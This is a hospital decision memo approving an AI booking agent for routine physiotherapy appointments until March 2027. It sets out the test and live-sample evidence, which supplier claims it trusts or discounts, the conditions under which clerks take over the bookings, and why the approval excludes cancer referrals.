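
> **Booking agent: decision of 4 January 2027.** I approve the agent only for routine physiotherapy appointments at this hospital until 31 March 2027, except for the possible effects of incidents missing from the supplier's log. A clerk found no serious error in 29,956 test writes based on last year's physiotherapy letters, or in 299 live bookings chosen at random. The live sample supports an error rate below 1 in 100, or about one booking a week, and I am approving the agent on that basis. The supplier's figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on the agent behaving in use as it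 does in tests. The agent correctly handled the supplier's whole list of odd inputs, including a letter dated 29 February, when we repeated those tests. The database rejected all 1,197 forbidden changes, and an inspector read every line of our schema mapping and found no errors. I am trusting the inspector's reading, the makers of the database and of the processor that signs the nightly hash, and the supplier's word that its sealed list of settings is complete. The supplier refused to show its support tickets, even without patients' names, so I have given no weight to its incident log, its signed letter or its record at other hospitals. Nobody can test every letter that the agent might receive. Clerks will take over the bookings if the nightly hash changes or fails to arrive, if the database accepts a forbidden change, if anyone changes the schema mapping or our records software, if an error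 harms a patient, or if we learn that the list of settings was incomplete. The supplier may install an urgent security repair if it reports the new hash the same day, and a clerk will then check another 299 live bookings. I have limited the approval to physiotherapy because our test letters and live sample came from that clinic, where staff can usually correct a wrong booking before it does much harm. An error rate of 1 in 100 would be far too high for cancer referrals, where losing an urgent flag could delay a patient's care irreversibly.
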